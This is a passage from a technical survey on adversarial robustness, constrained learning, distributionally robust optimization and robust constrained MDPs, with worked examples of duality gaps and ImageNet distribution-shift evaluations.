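Strong duality holds for convex problems in which some choice stays strictly within the limits, but it can fail for other problems. Suppose a developer has only two models. Model A has a loss of 0 and exceeds the harm limit by 1, and model B has a loss of 1 and stays below the limit by 1. Only B is allowed, so the constrained optimum is 1. The dual problem adds to each model's loss a weight $\lambda$ times the amount by which its harm exceeds the limit, which gives $\lambda$ for A and $1-\lambda$ for B. The smaller of these is at most 0.5, reached at $\lambda = 0.5$, so the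 duality gap is 0.5. The developer could achieve an average loss of 0.5 by tossing a fair coin between A and B for each user, which meets the limit on average.

Applying both rewritings in turn shows that, in a worst-case problem, the Lagrange multiplier on a constraint is the weight that the adversary puts on that case. If every constraint $L(f,u)\le t$ has a multiplier $\lambda_u$, the Lagrangian is $t+\sum_u\lambda_u(L(f,u)-t)$. Unless the multipliers sum to 1, the learner can lower this without limit by changing $t$. The adversary must therefore choose multipliers that form a probability distribution over $\mathcal{U}$, and the Lagrangian then equals the average loss under that distribution.

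### Robust learning with infinitely many constraints

The robust risk averages the worst loss around each example, so a single bound $t$ is not enough. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, give each example its own bound:

$$\min_{\theta,\,t}\;\mathbb{E}\big[t(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\le t(x,y)\ \text{ for almost every } x,\,y \text{ and } \delta\in\Delta$$

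Here $\Delta$ is the set of allowed perturbations. It is usually infinite, so the problem has infinitely many constraints. "Almost every" permits exceptions with total probability zero. For a continuous loss and a ball of perturbations, these exceptions do not matter, because a violation at one perturbation would extend to its neighbours.

The prices now form a probability density $\lambda(\delta\mid x,y)$ over the perturbations of each example, and the problem becomes

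$$\min_\theta\,\max_\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\lambda(\cdot\mid x,y)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big]$$

The attacker chooses a distribution over perturbations instead of a single perturbation, so the maximization is linear in $\lambda$ no matter how irregularly the loss depends on $\delta$.

Robey and colleagues' conclusion that robust training does not require finding the worst perturbation is true only in a limited sense. Suppose $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1 and the loss equals $\delta$, so the worst loss is 1. A uniform density gives an average loss of 0.5, a density proportional to the loss gives 0.67, and a uniform density between 0.9 and 1 gives 0.95. The average can get as close to 1 as one likes but never reaches it, because every density puts some weight on losses below 1. The equality with the robust risk therefore holds in the limit of increasingly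 concentrated densities, and any particular density that spreads its weight poses a milder problem.

Their training algorithm samples perturbations from a density roughly proportional to the loss, by taking noisy steps in the direction that increases the loss. It also imposes an ordinary constraint, a limit $\rho$ on the risk for unaltered images. It minimizes the robust risk subject to this limit, and increases the weight on the risk for unaltered images whenever the network exceeds the limit. On CIFAR-10 with $\rho=0.8$, the network classified 85.0% of unaltered images and 50.1% of attacked images correctly, compared with 83.8% and 48.1% for standard adversarial training. When they fixed the weight in advance, none of the ten weights they tried gave more than 49.5% accuracy under attack. A looser limit of $\rho=1.0$ raised accuracy under attack to 51.7% but lowered accuracy on unaltered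 images to 82.1%. The constraint lets a developer choose a point on this trade-off but does not remove it.

They also prove that the penalized problem on a finite sample has nearly the right optimal value if four conditions hold: the loss is convex in the network's output, the networks are flexible enough, some network satisfies the limit by a margin, and sample averages are close to true averages for every network. Then at least one solution of the penalized problem nearly satisfies the limit on new data. The theorem does not guarantee that training finds that solution rather than another with the same total of loss and penalty.

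### Domain generalization as a constrained problem

In *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, Robey and colleagues prove a connection that depends on assumptions about the world. They first assume a domain transformation model, in which a function $G$ turns an underlying input $X$ into the input $X^e$ seen in domain $e$, so that $X^e$ has the same distribution as $G(X,e)$. For tissue images, $X$ could be a sample under neutral conditions, and $G$ applies a hospital's stain and lighting. This assumption alone excludes little, since a complicated enough $G$ can turn almost any continuous distribution into any other.

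Their second assumption is that the transformation leaves the label alone:

$$P(Y=y\mid X=x)=P(Y^e=y\mid X^e=G(x,e))\quad\text{for every domain } e$$

They call this covariate shift, but unlike the usual meaning, theirs requires labels to be equally common in every domain. This excludes a cancer centre that sees twice as many tumours as other hospitals, even if any given image has the same label probabilities there as elsewhere. The assumption also excludes transformations that destroy information. If a blurry microscope makes a tumour and a healthy cell look identical, the blurred image cannot have the label probabilities of both. It excludes ColoredMNIST too, because the colour in that dataset depends on the label.

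Their Proposition 4.3 states that, under these two assumptions, domain generalization is equivalent to

$$\min_f\max_e\;\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)}\big[\ell(f(G(X,e)),Y)\big]$$

Under the first assumption, $G(X,e)$ has the same distribution as $X^e$. Under the second, the label probabilities given each input are also the same. The pair $(G(X,e),Y)$ therefore has the same distribution as $(X^e,Y^e)$, so any predictor has the same risk on both.

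This resembles the robust risk, except that the maximum is now outside the average. An attacker can choose a different change for each image, whereas a domain applies one transformation to all of them. Suppose one stain makes a classifier misclassify half the images and another stain makes it misclassify the other half. The classifier's worst domain risk is 50%, but an attacker who could pick the stain for each image would cause an error on every image.

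The next step introduces the constraint. A predictor is $G$-invariant if $f(x)=f(G(x,e))$ for every domain and almost every $x$, so that changing the hospital never changes the diagnosis. Proposition 4.5 states that, among invariant predictors, domain generalization is equivalent to

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x)=f(G(x,e))\ \text{ for every } e \text{ and almost every } x$$

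The proof replaces $f(G(X,e))$ with $f(X)$, which the constraint allows. The objective then no longer depends on the domain, so the maximum over domains has no effect.

The words "among invariant predictors" matter because the best predictor overall may not be invariant. Suppose patients' temperatures are 36, 37, 38 or 39 degrees, equally often, and 38 or more counts as a fever. One clinic has an accurate thermometer, and another clinic's reads one degree too high. Both assumptions hold, because $G$ adds a degree to the reading without changing who has a fever. Diagnosing a fever at readings of 38 or more gives no errors at the first clinic and misdiagnoses 25% of patients at the second. An invariant predictor has to treat 36 like 37, 37 like 38, and so on, so it gives every patient the same diagnosis and is wrong half the time. If a given input also has the same label probabilities in every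 domain, then those probabilities are equal at $x$ and $G(x,e)$, and the best possible predictor is invariant.

To train networks, Robey and colleagues allow a small average difference between $f(X)$ and $f(G(X,e))$ and add an adjustable penalty for any excess. Their bound on the method's error has terms for the allowed difference, the network's limited flexibility and the number of samples, but none for the number of domains seen in training. The thermometer example shows that it needs one. The constraint has no effect on a learner trained only at the accurate clinic, because $G$ changes nothing there. That learner makes no errors however many patients it sees, while the best invariant predictor is wrong half the time. The bound therefore also requires the assumption that the training domains restrict the predictor about as much as all domains together.

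In practice $G$ is unknown, so the method approximates it with an image-translation network trained on the training domains. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals, the method reached 94.8% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for ordinary training. On a set of satellite images, accuracy rose only from 51.3% to 52.3%. On ColoredMNIST, where the theorem does not apply, the method averaged 68.5% across three domains, compared with 40.7% for the best earlier method tested. The learned transformations turned a red 5 into a green 5, so the constraint stopped the classifier from using colour. Adding the transformed images to the training data without a constraint gave 48.3%, and using a fixed penalty for violating the constraint gave 58.1%. Much of the gain on this dataset therefore came from enforcing the constraint, not only from having the transformed images.

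### From sampled constraints to new ones

The scenario approach goes in the other direction, from satisfying constraints to generalizing. An engineer may want a design that satisfies a constraint for every possible condition $\delta$, such as every combination of load and temperature. Calafiore and Campi (2004), in *Uncertain convex programs*, studied an easier procedure, which draws $N$ conditions at random and finds the best design that satisfies the constraint for all of them. They analyzed how often that design will fail under a new condition.

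Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, give the sharpest possible general answer. Let the design have $d$ adjustable variables, let each condition impose a convex constraint, and let $V$ be the probability that the resulting design violates the constraint from a new random condition. Then

$$\Pr[V>\varepsilon]\;\le\;\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}$$

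The right side is the chance of getting fewer than $d$ heads in $N$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $\varepsilon$. With $d=10$ variables, $N=1{,}000$ sampled conditions and $\varepsilon=2\%$, the expected number of heads is 20, and the chance of fewer than 10 is about 0.5%. The design therefore has at most about a 0.5% chance of violating more than 2% of new constraints.

This is because only a few constraints determine the solution. A support constraint is one whose removal would change the solution, and a convex problem with $d$ variables has at most $d$ of them. Suppose we draw $N+1$ conditions and solve the problem using only the first $N$. If the solution violates the constraint from the last condition, that constraint is a support constraint of the full problem. Each condition is equally likely to be last, so this happens with probability at most $d/(N+1)$, or about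 1% in the example.

The full bound comes from problems that always have exactly $d$ support constraints. Let $F$ be the distribution of the violation rate when only $d$ conditions are drawn. If their solution has violation rate $\alpha$, it also satisfies $m-d$ further constraints with probability $(1-\alpha)^{m-d}$. Exactly one group of $d$ among $m$ conditions supports the solution, so

$$\binom{m}{d}\int_0^1(1-\alpha)^{m-d}\,dF(\alpha)=1\quad\text{for every } m\ge d$$

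Only $F(\alpha)=\alpha^d$ satisfies all these equations. Integrating over violation rates above $\varepsilon$ gives the binomial sum, which is exact for these problems. Campi and Garatti prove that this sum is an upper bound for all other convex problems. In one of their examples, the narrowest strip containing 1,650 random points in the plane has a probability of about 0.99999 of containing at least 99% of the distribution the points were drawn from.

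The bound holds for any distribution, but only if the new condition comes from the same distribution as the sampled ones. Suppose an engineer tunes a car's braking on 1,000 random road conditions in Boston and gets a violation rate of 2%. If no set of conditions is more than three times as likely in Singapore as in Boston, the violation rate in Singapore is at most 6%. If Singapore has conditions that never occur in Boston, the rate in Singapore could be as high as 100%. The factor of three defines an uncertainty set over distributions, which the engineer has to justify separately.

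The bound is also uninformative for most neural networks, because their constraints are not convex in the parameters and because its right side equals 1 when there are more variables than samples.

### Learning under constraints

In *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) develop a theory that covers more general predictors. In ordinary learning theory, a class of predictors is probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable if enough samples give, with high probability, a predictor whose risk is close to the best in the class. Their definition of constrained learnability also requires the predictor to nearly satisfy each constraint on an average, and to satisfy each pointwise constraint on all but a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data.

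Their main theorem states that a class is learnable with constraints if and only if it is learnable without them. The learner minimizes its average loss on the sample subject to the constraints on the sample. With $h$ for the standard measure of the class's complexity and $\delta$ for the allowed chance of failure, the number of samples needed grows as

$$\frac{h+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

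This is the same rate as for ordinary learning. The theorem bounds the number of samples needed but not the computing time, and finding a network that satisfies the constraints can still be hard. A weaker guarantee covers one way of finding such a network, which is to train with adjustable penalty weights on the constraints. This guarantee includes an extra error that grows with the penalty weights and shrinks as the networks become more flexible. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) extends the framework to losses that are not convex. Its definition of constrained learning allows a fixed shortfall in performance, and if that shortfall is as large as the largest possible loss, the definition only requires the predictor to satisfy the constraints.

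The guarantee requires samples from the distribution to which each constraint applies. A developer who adds low risk in Singapore as a constraint needs data from Singapore, which is then no longer an unseen domain. Similarly, Chamon and Ribeiro limit the loss on images produced by a particular attack method, so the theory covers new images from that method but not images from a stronger attack.

The theorem also depends on its definition of success. Boero and colleagues, including Chamon and Ribeiro, point out that the 2020 definition only requires that the risk not be much higher than the constrained optimum. With pointwise constraints, a predictor can also have a risk well below the optimum by violating constraints at points the sample missed. They require the risk to be neither much higher nor much lower than the optimum, and show that under this definition the usual conditions for learning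 no longer guarantee any particular rate.

Their example is the full version of the one-variable problem above. The task is to minimize $(\theta-1)^2$ subject to $\theta\le x$ for every $x$ that can occur between 0 and 1. The true solution is $\theta=0$, but a learner with $N$ samples sets $\theta$ to the smallest $x$ it has seen. If $x$ is uniform, a million samples typically bring the learner's objective value within a few millionths of the true optimum. If the probability of a value below $x$ is about $e^{-1/x}$ for small $x$, the smallest of a million samples is typically around 0.07, and the objective value is off by about 0.14. In both cases the learner violates only about one new constraint in a million. Missing the rare values near 0 can still cause a large error in the objective value, because those values determine the true solution.

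Boero and colleagues restore a guarantee by capping the Lagrange multiplier on each constraint. This is equivalent to letting the predictor violate some constraints for a fixed penalty per unit of violation, so the guarantee applies to a more lenient problem. They also distinguish their setting from robust optimization, where the user specifies the uncertainty set, whereas their constraints must hold across an unknown distribution that the learner sees only through samples.

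### Whether the rewritings are too cheap

The two general rewritings apply to nearly everything, so they show only that the problems share a template. A company that places a warehouse to minimize its longest delivery time is also solving a constrained problem, but that does not make logistics and adversarial robustness the same problem. Even after the rewritings, checking that the loss stays below $t$ for every perturbation still requires finding the worst perturbation or proving a bound on the loss it causes.

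The constraints also differ in whether the learner can loosen them. When they come from rewriting a worst case, the learner can always satisfy them by raising the bound $t$. A speed limit is fixed, and it may be impossible to meet along with other requirements. A better method for finding adversarial images also does not help the opponent in the Lagrangian game, which only sets the multipliers on the constraints.

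Small errors in the bound and in the weights also have different effects. If a predictor's bound $t$ is within one percentage point of the best possible, so is its worst loss. But for the agent that had to divide its time between two regions and a base, slightly wrong weights led to the wrong policy, and even the right weights gave every policy the same total, so they couldn't identify the right one.

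The objection is weaker against the results on domains and sampled constraints, because their assumptions can be false. Each assumption rules out cases that the original problem includes, such as a hospital with more tumours or a city with new road conditions. But the assumptions also remove much of the difficulty of OOD generalization, because anyone who knows $G$ for every domain already knows how the unseen domains differ from the training data.

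## Proofs that the reductions stop short

The translations between robustness, constraints and OOD generalization start from an uncertainty set that someone has already specified. If nobody knows the set, no method can guarantee good performance on new data. It is also hard to keep an agent within a limit when the dynamics of its environment are uncertain. This is easy to write as a worst-case problem with constraints, but the combined problem lacks properties that make constrained problems and robust problems manageable separately.

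### When nobody knows the uncertainty set

Suppose two domains, $A$ and $B$, have the same distribution of inputs, and every input has one of two labels in $A$ and the opposite label in $B$. Head gestures come close to this, since in Bulgaria a nod traditionally means "no" and a shake of the head means "yes". A predictor sees only the input, so it answers in the same way in both domains. Whenever its answer is wrong in $A$ it is right in $B$, and vice versa. Its two error rates therefore satisfy

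$$R_A(f)+R_B(f)=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \max\{R_A(f),R_B(f)\}\ge\tfrac12$$

A predictor that is wrong 5% of the time in $A$ is wrong 95% of the time in $B$. Random guessing is wrong 50% of the time in both, and no predictor has a lower worst-case error rate.

The proof does not depend on how the predictor learned, so more data from $A$ or a larger network cannot help. Unlabeled inputs from $B$ cannot help either, because they look exactly like inputs from $A$. If the labels differ on only a share $q$ of the inputs, the two error rates add up to at least $q$, so one of them is at least $q/2$.

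Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) can include both domains in its uncertainty set, and it then correctly gives 50% as the lowest worst-case risk. To do better, a developer needs knowledge of the world that justifies leaving $B$ out of the set. Adversarial robustness avoids the problem by assuming that an input keeps its label when an attacker perturbs it.

Often the training data determine the set only partly. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) study this case for linear predictors in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*. The robust risk is partially identified if the training data are compatible with several values of it. Suppose the activity of genes $X$ and $Y$ has risen and fallen together in every cell measured so far. $X$ may drive $Y$, or a third gene may drive both. Knocking out $X$ would lower $Y$ in the first case but not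 in the second, yet data from unaltered cells look the same in both.

To put numbers on this, let $X$ have mean 0 and variance 1, and let $Y$ equal $X$ plus noise of variance 1 in the training data. Write $b$ for the unknown effect of $X$ on $Y$, with the hidden gene responsible for the rest of the relationship. An intervention that shifts $X$ by $a$ then shifts $Y$ by $ba$, and the predictor $wX$ has a mean squared error of

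$$(1-w)^2+(b-w)^2a^2+1$$

The training data reveal nothing about $b$. Kostin and colleagues define the worst-case robust risk as the largest error over all allowed shifts and all values of $b$ that fit the data. It is infinite if $b$ can be arbitrarily large, so they assume a cap. If $b$ lies between $-2$ and $2$, the worst-case error is

$$(1-w)^2+(2+|w|)^2a^2+1$$

For a shift of $a=1$, the weight that best fits the training data, $w=1$, gives an error of 10, while ignoring $X$ gives 6, the lowest possible error. For a shift of $0.3$, the best weight is about 0.75. In the general theorem, too, the best linear predictor ignores directions absent from the training data if shifts in those directions can be large, and makes partial use of them if the shifts are small.

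Training data in which someone had already shifted $X$ would reveal $b$. If $b$ were 0, a weight of 0.5 would reduce the error under a shift of 1 to 1.5. The predictor is still a single weight on $X$ and the shift is still 1, so the improvement comes entirely from knowing more about the uncertainty set.

Kostin and colleagues tested this on gene-expression data, predicting the activity of each of 28 genes from the three genes most correlated with it. They trained on unaltered cells plus cells in which one of the three was knocked out. When the test cells had the same knockout, anchor regression and distributionally robust invariant gradients, which both protect against shifts seen in training, did best. When some test cells had a different knockout, both did worse than ordinary least squares, which is not designed for robustness. The predictor that minimizes the worst-case robust risk did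 better than all of them, although real gene activity may not follow the linear model it is based on.

The worst-case robust risk is also a maximum over an uncertainty set, only a larger one, so it still fits the shared template. The ranking of methods does not carry over, however, because the right method for the same formula depends on how much of the set the training data determine.

### A limit that must hold under every possible dynamics

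A robust constrained Markov decision process asks for a policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}V_r(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\min_{P\in\mathcal P}V_u(\pi,P)\ge d$$

Here $\mathcal P$ is the set of possible dynamics, $V_r$ is the expected discounted reward, and $V_u$ is the expected discounted total of a second quantity $u$, which must be at least $d$. A cap on cost takes this form if $u$ is minus the cost. If only one $P$ is possible, the problem is an ordinary constrained one (CMDP), and without the constraint it is an ordinary robust one. Researchers often treat the uncertainty as an opponent, called nature, who picks $P$. They usually assume that the set is rectangular, meaning that nature picks the transition probabilities for each state and action separately.

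In a CMDP, strong duality ensures that training on the single reward $r+\lambda u$, with the best multiplier $\lambda$, gives the right optimal value. Uncertainty about the dynamics can break this reduction because the worst dynamics for the reward may differ from the worst dynamics for the constraint. For a self-driving car, heavy traffic is the worst case for arriving on time, while an empty road may be the worst case for speeding. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, identify this as the core obstruction. The two minimizations over dynamics cannot be combined into one, so no single adversary represents both.

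Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) construct an example with two states, here called home and away, in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*. The agent starts at home. It gets a reward of 1 for each step at home and a constraint value of 1 for each step away. After each step away, it always returns home. At home it can stay or try to leave, and an attempt to leave succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The discount factor is 0.5.

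Every step counts toward either the reward or the constraint, so the two totals always add up to $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=2$. If the probability of success were known, guaranteeing a constraint value of $u$ would leave a reward of $2-u$, which is linear in $u$.

Now let the probability be uncertain, and let $x$ be the chance that the agent tries to leave whenever it is at home. If it actually leaves with probability $m$ per step at home, its expected discounted time away is $2m/(2+m)$. The worst case for the constraint is a success rate of 0.25, so $m=x/4$ and the agent can guarantee a constraint value of

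$$u=\frac{2x}{8+x}$$

The worst case for the reward is a success rate of 0.75, so $m=3x/4$ and the guaranteed reward is $16/(8+3x)$. Eliminating $x$ gives

$$\text{guaranteed reward}=\frac{2-u}{1+u}$$

This curve lies below the straight line between its endpoints. The agent never tries to leave at one endpoint ($u=0$, reward $2$) and always tries at the other ($u=2/9$, reward $16/11$).

Ma and colleagues require a constraint value of 1 and report a duality gap of $21/22$, but no policy of this kind can guarantee a constraint value above $2/9$, so the problem they state has no solution. Their construction works with a threshold of $1/9$. The agent then has to try to leave with probability $x=8/17$, and its guaranteed reward is $17/10$.

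If the constraint is instead given a multiplier $\lambda$, the agent maximizes its guaranteed reward plus $\lambda(u-1/9)$. Because the curve lies below the line joining its two ends, one of the ends always scores best. The agent never tries to leave when $\lambda$ is below $27/11$, which breaks the constraint, and always tries to leave when $\lambda$ is above $27/11$, which gives up more reward than necessary. At exactly $27/11$ both ends score $19/11$, which is the optimum of the dual problem, while the correct policy scores only $17/10$. The duality gap is therefore $19/11-17/10=3/110$, or about 0.027, and no multiplier gives either the right value or the right policy.

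The agent can close the gap by tossing a fair coin once before it starts. On heads it never tries to leave, and on tails it always tries. Its guaranteed constraint value then averages $1/9$ and its guaranteed reward averages $19/11$. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, prove that drawing one policy at random for the whole episode restores strong duality in general, provided some policy satisfies the constraints with a positive margin.

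Tossing a coin at every step wastes more reward than tossing it once when leaving turns out to be easy. Suppose nature raises the success rate from 0.25 to 0.75. An agent that tries with probability $8/17$ at each step then spends 2.7 times as long away as before, whereas one that always tries spends only about 2.5 times as long, because it cannot try again while it is away.

Ma and colleagues object that the single toss changes the problem, since the classical definition has the agent randomize at each step. The single toss also means that the constraint holds only on average across episodes. The agent spends no time away after heads, so half of all episodes fall short of the threshold and the other half make up for them. That may be acceptable for a budget but is less so for a safety limit.

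### Methods that work for the parts

*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) describes several standard methods, including pricing, that stop working when uncertainty and constraints occur together. Dynamic programming works out the best action in each state from the values of the states that may follow. It solves robust problems but not constrained ones, where the best action can depend on more than the current state's future value. Linear programming solves constrained problems because reward and cost are both linear in the time the agent spends on each action in each state, but uncertainty breaks this linearity.

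Policy gradient methods, which improve a policy in small steps, can handle uncertain dynamics or a constraint alone. Kitamura and colleagues prove that these methods can get stuck when the two are combined, even with only two possible dynamics and the best penalty weight. In their example, one of the dynamics is worst for the objective and the other is worst for the constraint. A small shift toward a better action improves the objective but worsens the constraint, and the two effects cancel, so the method stops even though a large change would help. The penalized cost at that point exceeds the minimum by at least $3\gamma/(16(1-\gamma))$, which is about 1.7 for a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9.

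To avoid the conflict, they used the general rewriting that replaces a worst case with a bound. Their algorithm searches for the lowest bound on cost that some policy can meet while satisfying the constraints. They originally presented it as the first algorithm guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy, but an erratum withdraws that result. The proof used a false identity, and finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard even for rectangular sets, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P equals NP. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), even deciding whether any policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard. The rewriting is still exact, but it does not make the problem easy to solve.

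Zhang and colleagues prove that another family of methods cannot solve robust constrained problems in general. These methods repeatedly pick the best action in each state, given the current estimate of future value, and update the estimate until it converges. They work for robust problems without constraints, and for constrained problems with a fixed penalty weight. When robustness and constraints are combined, an update that converges to the right value for every policy cannot also let the agent choose its action one state at a time.

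They also find a case where the method works. Suppose that with probability $\beta$ at each step nature can send the agent to any state, including a failure state where the agent stays for good and collects neither reward nor constraint value. Failure is then the worst outcome for both the reward and the constraint, so the problem reduces to an ordinary constrained one with the discount factor lowered from $\gamma$ to $\gamma(1-\beta)$. With $\gamma=0.95$, guarding against a 5% chance of such interference means planning with a discount factor of about 0.90. This exception supports the view that the method fails in other cases because the reward and the constraint have different worst cases.

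Other algorithms have the usual limitations. Ganguly and colleagues penalize violations heavily but give no credit for exceeding the threshold. Always trying to leave then scores only $16/11$ in the two-state example, and with a heavy enough penalty the best policy is close to the correct one. Finding that policy is still a hard optimization problem. Ma and colleagues' algorithm improves the constraint whenever the policy violates it and the reward otherwise. They prove that it comes close to the best policy, but only up to an error proportional to the width of the uncertainty set. As that width shrinks to zero, so does the error, and the algorithm matches the best known rate for ordinary constrained problems.

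### Why the agent needs a memory

In robust problems with rectangular sets, a policy that chooses its action from the current state alone can do as well as one with memory. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the agent and nature can choose in either order without changing the result. If nature chooses first, the agent faces an ordinary decision process, in which memory doesn't help. Memory therefore doesn't help when the agent chooses first either.

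Memory is also unnecessary in a CMDP, for a different reason. By choosing actions at random with suitable probabilities, a memoryless agent can spend the same share of its time on each action in each state as any agent with memory, and reward and cost depend only on those shares. But the suitable probabilities depend on the dynamics, and when the dynamics are uncertain, a memoryless agent must use the same probabilities for all the dynamics it might face.

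Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP*, give an example where this matters. An agent first passes through one of two states, which it cannot choose. Each has a nominal probability of one half, but nature can shift up to $\delta$ of probability from one to the other. The left state gives the agent 1 unit of reward, and the right state gives it 1 unit of constraint value. Both lead to a final state, where the agent chooses between 1 unit of reward and 1 unit of constraint value. Its expected total constraint value must be at least 1.

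Suppose the agent has no memory and chooses the constraint unit with probability $q$. The constraint is hardest to meet when the right state has probability $\tfrac12-\delta$, so the agent needs

$$\tfrac12-\delta+q\ge1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q\ge\tfrac12+\delta$$

The reward is lowest when the left state has probability $\tfrac12-\delta$, and is then

$$\tfrac12-\delta+(1-q)\le1-2\delta$$

An agent that tracks how much constraint value it still needs can do better. It takes the constraint unit if it came through the left state, where it already got its reward, and takes the reward if it came through the right state, where it met the constraint. (The paper's text mistakenly swaps these two choices.) It ends with 1 unit of each whatever nature does, so it guarantees a reward of 1. No policy can guarantee more, because the two totals always add up to 2 and the constraint requires at least 1.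 With $\delta=0.1$, the memoryless agent guarantees only 0.8.

If $\delta=0$, the memoryless agent also gets 1 by choosing at random with equal probabilities. Without the constraint, it would always take the reward. The loss of $2\delta$ therefore requires both the constraint and the uncertainty. The agent with memory takes the constraint unit exactly as often as it passes through the left state, so its behaviour adjusts to the true probabilities even though it never learns them.

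This loss is separate from the duality gap. For the memoryless agent, the guaranteed reward and the guaranteed constraint value both change linearly with $q$, so the gap is zero. A Lagrange multiplier of 1 gives the correct value of $1-2\delta$, and choosing randomly between memoryless policies at the start would not improve on it. Even with strong duality, an algorithm could therefore find the best memoryless policy and still miss a better one that uses memory.

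Memory does help in the two-state example, however. The agent that tosses a coin at the start must remember the result, and it can do better by also remembering whether it has been away. Suppose that with probability $5/9$ it keeps trying to leave until it succeeds once and afterwards stays at home, and that otherwise it never tries. It still guarantees a constraint value of $1/9$, but its guaranteed reward is $37/21$, or about 1.76, compared with 1.73 for the coin toss and 1.70 without memory.

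Ganguly and Ghosh build an algorithm on this idea by adding the remaining budget, the amount of constraint value the agent still needs, to the state. For an episode of $H$ steps and a tolerance of $\epsilon$, the algorithm distinguishes about $2H/\epsilon$ budget levels, or 200 for 100 steps and a tolerance of 1. It solves a constrained problem for the remaining budget at every step. This is stricter than the original constraint, which lets good episodes make up for bad ones. A policy that meets the original constraint only on average may fail the stepwise version, so the two problems can have different solutions.

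Constraints can make the best policy depend on how often each starting state occurs, as Tercan and Ozay (2025) point out in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Without constraints, one policy is best from every starting state. Suppose a car's trips start equally often in the city centre and in a suburb. Speeding saves 10 minutes from the centre and 4 from the suburb, but the car may speed on at most half of its trips. The best policy is to speed on every trip from the centre and on none from the suburb, which saves an average of 5 minutes per trip. If all trips then start in the centre, the same policy speeds on all of them, which is twice the limit. If they all start in the suburb, it saves no time, although speeding on half of them would save an average of 2 minutes per trip.

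To respect the limit for every mix of starting points, the car has to respect it from each one separately. Speeding on half the trips from each place does this, but on the original mix it saves only 3.5 minutes per trip instead of 5. In larger problems, trips from different starting points later pass through the same places, so the agent has to remember where it began. Tercan and Ozay note that such a policy always exists if the starting distribution is the only thing that is uncertain, but finding it means solving a separate problem for every starting state, which is intractable when there are many.

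## Experiments and comparisons on image classifiers

Researchers have often measured adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization in the same image classifiers. Image classification seldom involves limits on harm or cost, so the evidence concerns only those two properties. The infinity-Wasserstein equality covers only shifts that move every image by a small distance, so researchers need experiments to find out whether adversarial training helps with larger shifts. In most tests it has not helped, and it has often reduced accuracy when the shift breaks the usual link between objects and their backgrounds.

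### Comparing existing models

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 models in 213 test conditions. The models classify images from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers created the synthetic conditions by altering existing images with noise, blur, simulated fog or adversarial attacks, and used unaltered photographs from other sources for the natural conditions. ImageNetV2, for example, was collected by repeating the procedure that produced the original test set, and ObjectNet shows household objects in people's homes, from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds.

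Models that do well on the ordinary test set also tend to do well on shifted images, so a high score on shifted images does not show that a robustness method worked. Among 78 models with ordinary training, accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Taori and colleagues therefore subtract the accuracy that this trend predicts. If $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is a model's accuracy on the standard test set, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ its accuracy on the shifted one and $\beta$ the trend, its effective robustness is

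$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Suppose model A falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and model B falls from 90% to 76%, while ordinary models with the same starting accuracies fall to 70% and 80%. Model B is still slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but A's effective robustness is 5 points and B's is $-4$. A method can also raise effective robustness while making a model less accurate on both test sets, so Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that the method causes. They count a method as useful only if both measures are positive.

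By this standard, robustness to synthetic changes was a poor predictor of robustness to natural ones. Among models with non-standard training, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and $-0.05$ with robustness to adversarial attacks.

Training on more data was the main exception, but the gains were small and uneven. One of the best models, trained on 300 million extra images, reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another model trained on the same images had slightly negative effective robustness. When the researchers trained models on random fractions of ImageNet, accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change, so the number of images cannot be the whole explanation. They suggest that image diversity or label quality may matter.

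The weak correlation for corruptions depends partly on which corruptions the test includes. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, sorted 40 corruptions into six categories, such as blurs and colour distortions, according to whether training on one corruption helped with another. They then built test sets with equal numbers from each category. Across 21 models, robustness to the largest of these sets had an average correlation between 0.71 and 0.80 with robustness to five natural shifts. They measured robustness as the loss of accuracy under a shift, without subtracting a trend, which may partly explain why their correlations were higher. They also left out adversarial attacks, so their result is not evidence for or against the correlation of $-0.05$.

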